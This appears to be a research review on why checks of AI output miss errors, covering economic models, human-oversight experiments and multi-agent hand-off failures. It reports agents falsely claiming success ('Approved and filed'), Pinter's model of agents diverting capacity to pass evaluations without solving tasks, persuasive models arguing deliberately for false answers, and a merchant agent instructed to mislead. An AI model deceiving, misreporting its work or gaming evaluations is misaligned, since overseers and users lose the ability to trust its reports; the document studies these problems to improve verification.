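*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that the gap between what AI can do and what people can check will keep widening. In the paper's model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and experience and on how long mistakes take to show. AI therefore takes on more tasks that people can't afford to verify. A company that deploys an unverified agent keeps the gains while other people bear some of the risk, so deployment can be in the company's interest even when it leaves everyone else worse off.

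Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, which AI is taking over, while experts help to train their replacements by turning what they know into data. Using AI to check AI could make up for the shortage, but they warn that it creates false confidence when the systems miss the same errors.

Cheaper automation doesn't by itself make a check less worthwhile to a company, because the company compares the cost of the check with the losses it would avoid, and the cost of producing the output doesn't change either. But cheaper automation does affect which outputs companies produce. Suppose an AI agent's output earns a company $15, one output in ten is wrong, and an error costs the company $100 and outsiders another $100. If the output costs $8 to produce, the company would lose $3 on average by using it unchecked, so it doesn't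 produce it. If the production cost falls to $1, the company makes $4 on average by using the output unchecked, while outsiders lose $10 on average. The company still won't pay $10 for a check that saves it $6.

More output can also leave each reviewer with more to check if the number of reviewers stays about the same. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers fell behind as output grew, although AI reviews may have made up for it.

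The prediction is weakest where a check doesn't require judgement from a person or another language model. *Three Ceilings* gives compilation, formal proof and reconciliation against an independent ledger as examples. These checks can become cheaper as automation does, although someone still has to decide what the program should do or what the proof should establish. In law, medicine and auditing, people or AI models do all the reviewing. Catalini and colleagues note that early AI products succeeded mostly where people could verify the output in seconds, so companies may also avoid tasks that are too hard to check.

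To counter the problem, Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make companies bear the risks they create, along with public investment in verification. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives a reason why simply buying more verification might not help. In his model, companies give computing capacity *A* to an AI agent, which diverts some amount *b* to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

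*m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*)

Here Π is the company's profit from the remaining capacity, *m* is the share of profit people can expect to keep, and *f* is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. More diversion across the economy lowers *m* by raising the risk of a loss that hits every company.

Falling wages limit, to some extent, how much capacity the agents divert. When the agents divert a lot, companies have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents care partly about profit, they divert less.

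In an extension of Pinter's model, owners can pay for verification that reduces an agent's incentive to divert. If one company does this, wages hardly change. If all of them do, useful AI work increases, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the reduction in diversion. Pinter therefore finds that more spending on verification doesn't necessarily make people better off if AI capacity stays the same.

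Individual owners ignore two opposing effects of verification when they decide how much to do. Verification lowers every other company's risk of a loss, so owners may do too little of it, as Catalini and colleagues expect. But it also pushes up wages and weakens the discipline on other companies' agents, so owners may instead do too much. Which effect is larger depends on their sizes, and Pinter's estimates come from asking language models for plausible values, not from data on real agents.

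Pinter also finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off. The shift reduces diversion without giving up useful production. Catalini and colleagues' call to expand verification alongside AI is compatible with this result if some of the money comes from expanding AI capacity more slowly.

The wage effect probably matters less for ordinary errors in a chatbot's answer. Pinter models agents that divert capacity on purpose and excludes honest failures, such as an unsuccessful attempt to fix a bug. Verification in his model works by changing the agent's incentives, whereas a consultant who looks up a market figure can find a mistake whatever happens to wages.

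## How often a human check finds the error

Most of the worked examples above assume that a check exposes 60% of errors. In experiments that plant errors, the share people reject ranges from under 10% to about 80%. Most of these experiments don't measure the detection rate *d* on its own, because they record whether people accepted a wrong output but not whether they checked it.

The share of planted errors that people reject is therefore closer to the share of outputs they check multiplied by the share of errors they recognise when they check. If people reject 14%, they may have checked every output and recognised one error in seven, or checked one output in seven and recognised every error in those. A clearer explanation of each output would help people who check but miss the error, but not people who accept the output without reading it.

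### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people who approve nearly every permission prompt would notice a harmful one. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

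Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. It allowed six that testers refused.

These counts suggest that a person would add little as a second check. Testers refused 5% of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have cut the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. Some commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

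Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts, so by then the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones. The drop fits vigilance decline, in which people become more likely to miss rare signals the longer they watch for them. But each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed that command at random. People who approve everything without reading get through more prompts in a session, so the testers who reached 50 may have been hasty from the start.

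The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Some may have recognised the command and approved it because nothing in the test environment mattered, in which case 13.6% understates how many noticed. But people who know somebody is evaluating them usually take more care.

Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate. A reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Anthropic reports that about 10% of recent sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but not how many of the blocks were justified. Anthropic published the experiment in its announcement that automated review would become the default, so it had an interest in the result.

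Data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approve manually may do riskier work. The gap in the experiment is still hard to explain away, because even if three times as many people would refuse the command on their own computers as did in the experiment, the automated reviewer would catch it more than twice as often as people would.

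### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

People who don't know the right answer can still avoid an error by declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues used film questions to test whether a chatbot's wrong advice makes people less willing to decline. In the first experiment (314 people), those who could ask the chatbot declined 6% of questions, while those who couldn't declined 36%. In a replication with 310 people, the figures were 3% and 44%.

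Without money at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly when they had no access to the chatbot and 9.2% when they did. The researchers assigned access at random, so the advice must have led people to miss about two-thirds of the questions they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it was 29.6 out of 100 without access and 75.9 with it.

The last experiment (853 people) comes closest to measuring detection, because the advice appeared on every question whether or not people wanted it. With no money at stake, people who saw the advice avoided a wrong answer on 8% of questions, by answering correctly (7%) or declining to answer (1%), compared with 62% for people without advice. With money at stake, the figures were 21% with advice and 66% without.

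These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers picked questions their chatbot got wrong. Several newer models they tried often answered most of the questions correctly.

### Advisers that are consistently wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people notice when a chatbot keeps misleading them over repeated conversations. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In most conditions, the adviser was a language model told to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. It argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how far people still followed it. They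 told participants not to use outside sources, so participants could check only by reasoning or by questioning the adviser.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the adviser always disagreed with them. They adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had been right on the first four questions and 61% of the time if it had been wrong on all four. In the second experiment, 128 students never learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%. The researchers estimated that people this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

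The students in the second experiment had some sense that something was wrong. They rated the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it just as often.

The third experiment (420 students) was a harder test for the adviser. The last question was the one each student had already answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly chose which students learned the correct answers along the way. The table shows how often students who talked with the adviser gave up their correct answer.

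| | Adviser right on first four | Adviser wrong on first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. With feedback, students became much better at resisting a bad adviser, but they caught the first error from a previously reliable adviser only a third of the time.

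Other students in the same experiment saw a one-line message naming an answer, with no conversation. Across all conditions, the message led 17% to give up their correct answer, compared with 42% for the conversation.

In the fourth experiment, with 386 participants recruited online, some advisers were other participants and the rest were GPT-5. When arguing for a false answer on the last question, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time and people 33%. When the answer was true, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time and people 65%.

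These experiments were a severe test because the models' output was meant to deceive. A chatbot may defend an ordinary mistake less skilfully, and people with a search engine could catch more errors. But the setting without feedback is common in practice. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know and may learn the truth late or never.

### How people who catch errors behave

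Liu and colleagues gave 77 people a chatbot seeded with false statements and looked at what the more successful participants did differently. Each of the three tasks allowed a different kind of check. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, and had only their own knowledge to check the chatbot's wrong ranking against. They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and could compare the text with the chatbot's version, which contained 11 altered facts. They also planned a trip to Copenhagen, and could search the web to check what the chatbot told them, which included 20 false travel details.

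The researchers logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, then grouped similar stretches of activity. People who kept fewer of the chatbot's errors tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot. In the ranking task, they read its answer and then worked through the items alone, while people who kept more errors went back to the chatbot for each item. In the travel task, people who kept more errors pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while people who kept fewer errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text.

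People sometimes doubted the chatbot's answers but followed them anyway. In a task that involved ranking 15 items for surviving on the moon, the chatbot put a box of matches third, while experts put it last. Nine people paused for a long time and then typed follow-up questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", yet still followed the chatbot closely. One participant described giving it reasons for disagreeing and said "it convinced me".

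Liu and colleagues suggest that these people sensed a problem but failed to look for outside evidence. But the ranking task didn't allow outside sources, so anyone with doubts could only trust their own knowledge or ask the chatbot again. The results are also correlational. Careful people may both read the task first and catch more errors, so telling everyone to read first might change little. Each task had a 15-minute limit, which may have led some people to paste text they would otherwise have checked.

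### Questioning the chatbot and searching the web

Questioning a chatbot exposes some errors, but it can also lead people to abandon correct answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong on exactly one.

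People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model was wrong. The overall accuracy implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had right, or roughly 18% of its correct answers. The term *f* in the fuller formula for residual error measures these added errors. Here they outnumbered the errors that people caught, so people would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

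Even the 37.5% overstates what questioning achieved, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one beforehand. In 40, people got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both, so questioning exposed about a fifth of the wrong answers.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers research GPT-4's answers online. Each person worked through 48 questions over several weeks, aiming for about 20 minutes of research on each, without using other AI systems. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Participants' final answers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had a list of research questions written by GPT-4. After about 16 hours of checking each, they were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer.

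The research raised the average probability that people gave to the correct answer, but it also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers when those were wrong. The questions were hard for non-specialists, and the researchers had written or reworded them so that people couldn't find the answer by searching for the question itself. Checking a date or a price online should work much better.

### Why checks miss errors

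The experiments give very different rates, partly because people had different things to check against.

| Wrong output | What people could check it against | Share who avoided the error |
|---|---|---|
| Film detail, no money at stake (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Mostly memory | 8% |
| Dangerous command (Anthropic) | Knowledge of commands | 13.6% |
| Answer to a specialist question (Recchia and colleagues) | The chatbot's replies | 37.5% |
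| Argument against a confident, correct answer, without feedback (Jones and colleagues) | Reasoning and the adviser's replies | 52–62% |
| The same, after feedback on four earlier errors (Jones and colleagues) | Reasoning, the adviser's replies and its record | 79% |

The percentages can't be used to rank how careful people were, because errors are easier to avoid by guessing on some questions than on others. Someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would avoid half of its errors on a two-option question, but couldn't get the colour of a film costume that way.

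People may miss rare errors because they have learned to trust the system or because their attention fades. Jones and colleagues isolated the effect of learned trust. When students received feedback, they caught 33% of errors from an adviser that had been right four times and 79% from one that had been wrong four times. It is less certain that attention fades. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests it might, but none of these experiments varied how often errors occurred over a long session.

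The comparison between a conversation and a one-line message shows that a chatbot persuades people with more than the answer itself. Polished prose may not be the reason, because the conversation also added arguments and replies to objections. The adviser was more successful when the opening message included flattery, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. To isolate fluency, an experiment would have to present the same argument in both good and bad prose.

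Checking whether an AI output is plausible depends on what people already know. In the combined data from Jones and colleagues, a language model would be expected to talk people out of a correct answer 82% of the time if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. Confidence made less difference for people who started with a wrong answer. This is a correlation because researchers can't randomly assign people's prior knowledge, although an experiment could teach some of them the subject first.

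**Asking the same system again.** A chatbot's replies can expose an error if it contradicts itself or gives in. When the models in Jones and colleagues' experiments conceded, their success in changing people's minds dropped from 71% to 8%. But they conceded in only 11% of conversations where they argued for a false answer and the participant initially disagreed. Nearly half of the concessions came from one puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles every day, where the false answer was hard to defend. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. All these models had instructions to persuade, but an ordinary chatbot may give in far too easily. None of the experiments randomly assigned doubters to ask either the same chatbot or an independent source, so they can't show how much people lose by asking the same one.

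**Searching for confirmation.** People who have seen an answer may look for evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. The freelancers' growing confidence fits this explanation, but they may also have misread difficult legal and medical sources. Only ten people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer, too few for a firm comparison. The study of 192 people provides better evidence. A random half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and they were more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, as one would expect if people otherwise neglect the alternative. But Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, and the extra arguments didn't clearly improve accuracy overall.

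## Whether AI agents check what they and other agents report

Suppose one AI agent looks up the size of the heat pump market and passes the figure to a second agent, which writes the report. The second agent usually receives a plain text message, which may include no source and no indication of how certain the figure is. It may also be unable to open the documents that the first agent read. In that case, it can only compare the figure with what its own language model has learned or ask the first agent again.

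In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied hand-offs like this one in more than 2,500 recorded runs. Agents built on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor worked for different people or organisations on legal, sales, security and other tasks. Each agent had its own documents and tools and could reach the others only by message. In one legal task, a specialist agent told the lead agent that it had only one email and listed the reports it didn't have. Other specialists answered from assumptions in the lead's request without saying they lacked the file. A lead agent that sees only the text can't easily tell such an answer from a well-founded one.

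A confidence score does little to help an agent tell whether another agent's answer is right. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents debate questions over several rounds, sharing their answers, explanations and confidence. In the final round, average confidence was 93% in debates that ended with the right answer and 89% in those that ended with a wrong one. Confidence also rose more during the debates that ended with a wrong answer, by 10.5 points compared with 5.5.

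An agent can check its own work before it reports success. It can also check tool results and claims from other agents. The evidence differs for each of these checks.

### An agent's own work

Agents sometimes report things that their own records don't support. In a contract negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent found no approval record in the expected place. In several legal tasks, the lead agent described files as "not provided" in its final document, although another agent held them and the lead had never asked for them.

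Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, tried to measure how often such reports are wrong. They examined ten announcements on AITRAP, a live platform where 19 agents solve problems and share the results. Each announcement claimed that a particular code fix had passed. They searched the file named in each announcement for the protective code it described, and did not find that code in four of the ten cases.

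This result shows very little. Even if the ten claims were a random sample of agents' claims, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 12% to 74%. The code for all four failed claims also existed. Two fixes were in a different file, and one was in a file with the right name in another directory. The fourth was apparently in the file that the announcement named, and Lei and Lei say they can't reproduce that failure. The 40% therefore mostly measures wrong or ambiguous directions to a fix, and is poor evidence that fixes were missing. But Lei and Lei never ran the code, so some of the six claims that passed may describe fixes that don't work.

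Another of their tests required the file to have changed at or after the time of the announcement. Three claims failed this test, but a true claim would also fail if the agent fixed the file before announcing the fix and didn't change it again. Lei and Lei helped run the system they audited, and one of them operates the account that announced the fixes, so it is unclear to what extent, if at all, the claims came from an AI agent.

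Researchers often classify failures like these with the scheme in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied seven multi-agent frameworks on over 200 tasks, with six expert annotators, and sorted the failures into faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. Poor verification includes stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, and approving a wrong output. The systems in the study are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents.

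*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) studied agents that carry out investigations. Agents approved a wrong output in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. The paper concludes that verification failures strongly predict task failure. Part of the gap follows from the definition, because a failed run ends with a wrong output that an agent can approve, while a successful run contains wrong outputs only along the way. But the figures show that these agents often checked something and still accepted the error, so a count of checks would overstate how well the checks worked.

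None of these studies counts how often coding agents run tests before they report success, or how often research agents open the sources they cite. Such counts would directly measure the check rate *v* for agents. They should also be easier to collect for agents than for people, because an agent's log can record every command it runs and every page it opens.

### A tool's result

If a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, an agent can catch the mistake by redoing the calculation, which gives 127. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this. In more than ten million trials with twelve open-weight models, they measured whether a model could solve a problem alone, whether it could judge a proposed answer, and what it answered when the proposed answer was presented as a tool's output or a user's message.

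On arithmetic, all nine models tested accepted wrong answers more often from a tool than from a user. They also accepted more wrong answers from a user who wrote "my calculator showed" than from one who wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of about 18 percentage points. The models had no evidence that anyone had used a calculator. An agent's claim that it ran the tests or looked up a figure could plausibly have the same effect, even if the agent did neither.

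A wrong result from a tool can do the most harm to an agent that could have solved the problem without it. On problems that models solved about 76% of the time on their own, a wrong answer close to the right one cut their success rate to 22%. On problems they almost never solved on their own (0.4%), the same kind of wrong answer raised their success rate to 16%, perhaps because it pointed them towards the right range. An agent that is good at a task may therefore do better if it works out its own answer before looking at the tool's.

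Agents can also accept a tool's error message too readily. In one task set by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a team of agents had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup, and only one of them could reach the web. Its built-in browsing tool rejected two requests, so the agent told the others that it had no web access, and the team failed. In another run, an agent in the same position sent a request from the command line and found the answer.

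### Another agent's claim

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent reopened a document or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. Agents occasionally redid calculations. For example, one buyer's agent recomputed the terms of a contract instead of copying the seller's figures. But when a lead agent received quotations from news sites, it filed its answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. This was not overreliance, because the quotations were genuine, but the agent was right only by luck.

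Finding zero checks in over 2,500 runs is striking, but it doesn't mean the check rate was 0%, because many of the claims concerned private documents that the receiving agent couldn't open. The researchers don't report how many claims an agent could have checked. They also searched the logs partly with automated tagging, which they acknowledge may have missed some behaviour. The result is most worrying for agents in separate organisations, because agents that share a workspace can open each other's files more easily, though they may not do so.

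Sometimes an agent noticed a contradiction and then dropped it. A shopping agent needed eight tents, and a merchant's agent claimed that only two were left. The shopping agent pointed out that a public warehouse record suggested otherwise and asked how many were in stock. The merchant's agent refused to say (there were 40), and the shopping agent gave up on the purchase, so its check had no effect on the outcome. The merchant's agent had been instructed to mislead, which makes this a harder case than an honest mistake.

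*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which a pipeline of agents estimated a probability. Later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence. This is a single case, and the pipeline's strict order gave the later agents no chance to check.

The largest set of counts comes from Pitre and colleagues' study of debates between agents. They ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, coding and other subjects, then used language models to classify what went wrong in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Agents had some problem with tools or evidence in 1,430 of these debates (45%).

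| Problem with evidence | Failed debates | Share of all 3,211 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents didn't find it, or matched it to the wrong thing | 715 | 22% |
| It was weak, invented or didn't support the claim | 567 | 18% |
| Agents ignored a relevant result or didn't share it | 300 | 9% |
| Agents misread it | 14 | 0.4% |

A debate can appear in more than one row. The labels are reasonably reliable, since they agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 200 debates. But they don't show that poor evidence caused the failures. Pitre and colleagues found problems with tools or evidence in 39% of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, compared with 38% of failed debates on the same mix of subjects.

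The failed debates differed from the successful ones more in what agents did after a mistake. Agents agreed too early, without checking independently, in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. After agreeing too early, they were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as agents at the same stage of other debates. The order of events suggests that agreement discourages checking, but hard questions could lead to both early agreement and less checking.

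The comparison may also be biased, because the model that labelled the failed debates was told they had failed, while the model that labelled the successful ones wasn't told the outcome. A model told that the answer was wrong may be more likely to label an agreement premature. The debates also used open-weight models, some of them small, so the counts may not apply to the best current agents.

### Why an agent that can check may not

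An agent may fail to check a claim because it has nothing to check it against. Pitre and colleagues tested part of this explanation by giving agents the same questions with and without the ability to retrieve documents. On questions that require facts from several documents, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The experiment doesn't show how often agents used the documents to check each other, and they could have improved by finding the right facts at the start.

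Agents may also run out of time or computing budget on long tasks, but this can't explain what Kawada and Kellis observed in their physics and biology problems. Models could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) of working before answering, yet ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer. One exception was Gemma 4 31B, whose acceptance of wrong answers fell from 45% in the third of trials with the least working to 21% in the third with the most. Kawada and Kellis didn't assign the amount of working at random, so the problems on which the model wrote more may have differed in other ways.

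The same study provides the best evidence that a model can recognise an invalid answer and use it anyway. It included logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, because checking only requires going through a long list of conditions. When asked to solve a puzzle and shown an invalid solution, all twelve models adopted it at least 93% of the time. When asked only to judge the invalid solutions, with room to work through them, eleven models rejected at least 90% of them and the other rejected 73%. Each model still adopted at least 93% of the solutions it rejected when judging, and Qwen3 32B, which rejected every invalid solution, adopted all of them.

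The judging and the solving took place in separate trials, so a model that adopted an invalid solution hadn't first written that it was invalid. It had only shown in another trial that it could work this out. The result therefore explains why an agent might not check unless asked, but it doesn't show what an agent does when it can see its own verdict. The judging test with working also contained only invalid solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. A separate test on individual conditions suggests that most of the models had some real ability to check, since eleven scored between 67% and 100%, where guessing would give 50%.

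The gap also appeared in physics and biology problems, where models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, depending on the model and the problem. Rejecting a wrong answer made models measurably less likely to adopt it in only one type of problem, matching a DNA strand to its complement, which was the easiest to check.

Kawada and Kellis also looked for the gap inside the models. The last digit offers a simple check on a sum or product, because an answer that ends in the wrong digit must be wrong. They could tell better than chance from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B whether a proposed answer passed this check. But when they altered that activity directly, the model's answers hardly changed. The same intervention did change the answers of a Gemma model. This causal test is stronger evidence than a correlation between checking and accuracy, but it covers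 only a few small models and one kind of check.

Instructions affect whether agents consult each other at all. In the legal tasks of Shekkizhar and colleagues, lead agents tended to contact specialists when the task named the documents those specialists held. When it didn't, they often contacted nobody, even though a directory listed every agent. These tasks didn't test whether an instruction such as "verify every claim" would lead to a useful check.

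Rewards that favour finishing a task could discourage agents from checking, because checking takes effort and the agent gains little from catching an error. People skip checks for the same reason. One lead agent contacted none of its four specialists and still scored 0.75 out of 1 for its document. If developers trained agents on scores like that, an agent would often lose no reward by missing an error, while unnecessary checks would still take effort. But neither Shekkizhar and colleagues nor Kawada and Kellis varied the rewards during training, so this explanation remains a guess for these agents.

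### When one model can check another

A second model is useful as a checker if it gets right what the first one gets wrong, and its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it does. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 figures and gets 100 wrong. A checking agent works out each figure again, also gets 100 wrong, and flags any disagreement. When both get the same figure wrong, their answers match 87% of the time, so the checker misses most of these errors. The 87% is how often models that erred on the Colombian law questions chose the same wrong option.

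| | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Checker also wrong, out of the 100 wrong figures | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong figures that pass the check | 9 | 52 |
| Detection rate *d* | 91% | 48% |
| Correct figures that the checker flags | 90 | 40 |

The two checkers are equally accurate, but one detects almost twice as many errors as the other. The one that detects fewer also raises fewer false alarms, so a company that judged checkers by how smoothly work went might prefer it. In both cases, a disagreement shows only that at least one agent is wrong, and somebody still has to find out which.

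Kawada and Kellis provide current evidence that models are especially bad at rejecting their own typical mistakes. For each arithmetic problem, they found the wrong answer that a model gave most often when working alone. They then presented the model with that answer, or with another wrong answer about equally far from the correct one, as coming from a tool or a user, and compared how often it accepted each. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own typical mistake 65% of the time and the others 6%. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted their typical mistakes 99% of the time and the others about 65%. All nine models showed the effect, although a few accepted so many wrong answers of both kinds that the difference could only be small.

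These models had to solve a problem, not review another agent's work, and the researchers supplied the mistakes. The experiment therefore shows what happens when errors coincide, but not how often they do. How often depends heavily on the models and the questions, and the studies of shared errors described earlier gave mixed results. A model from a different developer is probably a safer checker than a copy of the model being checked, but a difference in developer is only weak evidence that two models make different errors.

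Adding more checkers helps less if they see each other's answers. In debates run by Pitre and colleagues, groups whose initial majority was wrong reached the right answer only about a third of the time. With three agents, a correct minority lost in 11% of debates and prevailed in 8%. With seven agents, it lost in 18% and prevailed in 2.5%. The larger groups started with more opinions, but the agents then changed them to agree with each other. Having each agent record an answer before reading the others' would keep the checks more independent, and someone could then compare the evidence where the answers differ.

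A checker can also have something the first agent lacked, such as a source or a program that tests the result. In one software task, Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded an automatic comparison that rejected a result because its numbers differed too much from the expected ones, so no agent had to decide whether to make that check. Asking a model only to judge an output may also work better than giving it the output and relying on it to object, since Kawada and Kellis's models rejected many invalid solutions when judging was their whole task.

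For a check to be useful, its result has to affect what happens next. In another of the software tasks, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but its message could not stop the release, and the agent in charge shipped the code anyway.

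## How an unchecked error passes through a chain of agents

Suppose an agent looks up the size of the heat pump market and gets it wrong, and the figure passes through four hand-offs before it reaches a client. At each hand-off, the receiving agent checks half of the figures it gets (*v* = 50%), and a check exposes 60% of errors (*d*). The error has a 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% chance of getting past each hand-off, and a 0.7⁴ = 24% chance of getting past all four. If 10% of the first agent's figures are wrong, 2.4% of those that reach the client are wrong.

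This calculation makes longer chains look safer because it counts every extra agent as another chance to catch the error and leaves out the errors that the later agents make themselves. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, gives the opposite calculation as a rough guide. If each of *n* agents does its job correctly with probability *p*, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, so five agents that are each right 95% of the time all succeed only 77% of the time. In a combined calculation, if each hand-off removes 30% of the errors and the receiving agent then adds errors equal to 5% of all figures, the error rate rises from 10% to 15% after four hand-offs and levels off at about 17%.

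The 24% figure also depends on the checks being independent, meaning that an error that gets past one agent is no more likely to get past the next. If agents instead always missed half of the errors, such as those that look plausible, and caught the other half 60% of the time at each hand-off, 51% of errors would survive all four hand-offs. An agent shown all of the original errors would still catch 30% of them on average.

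Finally, the calculation assumes that the error stays equally visible. It often doesn't, because agents usually calculate with a figure, interpret it and write about it rather than just copying it.

### How a wrong figure becomes a conclusion

*The Hallucination Snowball* gives the example of a report on the aircraft maker Boeing. A researcher agent gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. An analyst agent calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. A writer agent turns this into "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chains. A reviewer agent, which has no source documents, approves the report because it is well structured and consistent.

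Anyone could have checked the figure against Boeing's accounts at the start, but a reader of the final conclusion would first have to trace it back to the growth rate and then to the figure. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. With the true figure, costs in this example would have fallen by 4%, so there would be no headwinds to explain.

The researchers built a pipeline with these four agents and planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's answers to 140 questions about company filings. They changed dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims in each agent's output without seeing any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

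| Output checked | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors the program detected |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In the final reports, neither method detected 82 of the errors (23.7%). Detection fell most at the first hand-off, where raw figures became calculations, and hardly changed at the last, where the reviewer mostly left the text unchanged.

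Detection may have declined partly because some errors were no longer in the text. In a second version of the pipeline, which had no checks, 92% of the wrong numbers were still in the analyst's output but only 66% were in the writer's. The detection rates don't separate errors that became harder to recognise from errors that an agent left out. Leaving out a wrong number can still cause harm, because a growth rate calculated from it may remain.

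### Where to put a check

The second version used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents. Without verification, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check at each of the three hand-offs. Checking at each hand-off also raised the share of reports free of planted errors from 18.6% to 68.6%. The checks were ordinary code that compared numbers with reference values. At the hand-offs, the code also attached a correction for the next agent to use.

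This comparison understates the value of a final check, because the researchers let the check flag errors in a finished report but not correct them. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is therefore probably due to chance. A similar program detected 67% of the errors in the first pipeline's final reports, so a company that held back flagged reports, or returned them for correction, could do much better than 58.4%.

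*The Hallucination Snowball* models how an error passes between agents as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to another state depends only on the error's current state. The four states are a raw fact, a derived figure, a narrative claim and an "invisible" error that a reviewer has approved.

| Current state | Caught at the hand-off | Escapes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fact | 75.4% | 24.6% | Derived figure |
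| Derived figure | 51.7% | 48.3% | Narrative claim |
| Narrative claim | 10.7% | 89.3% | Invisible |

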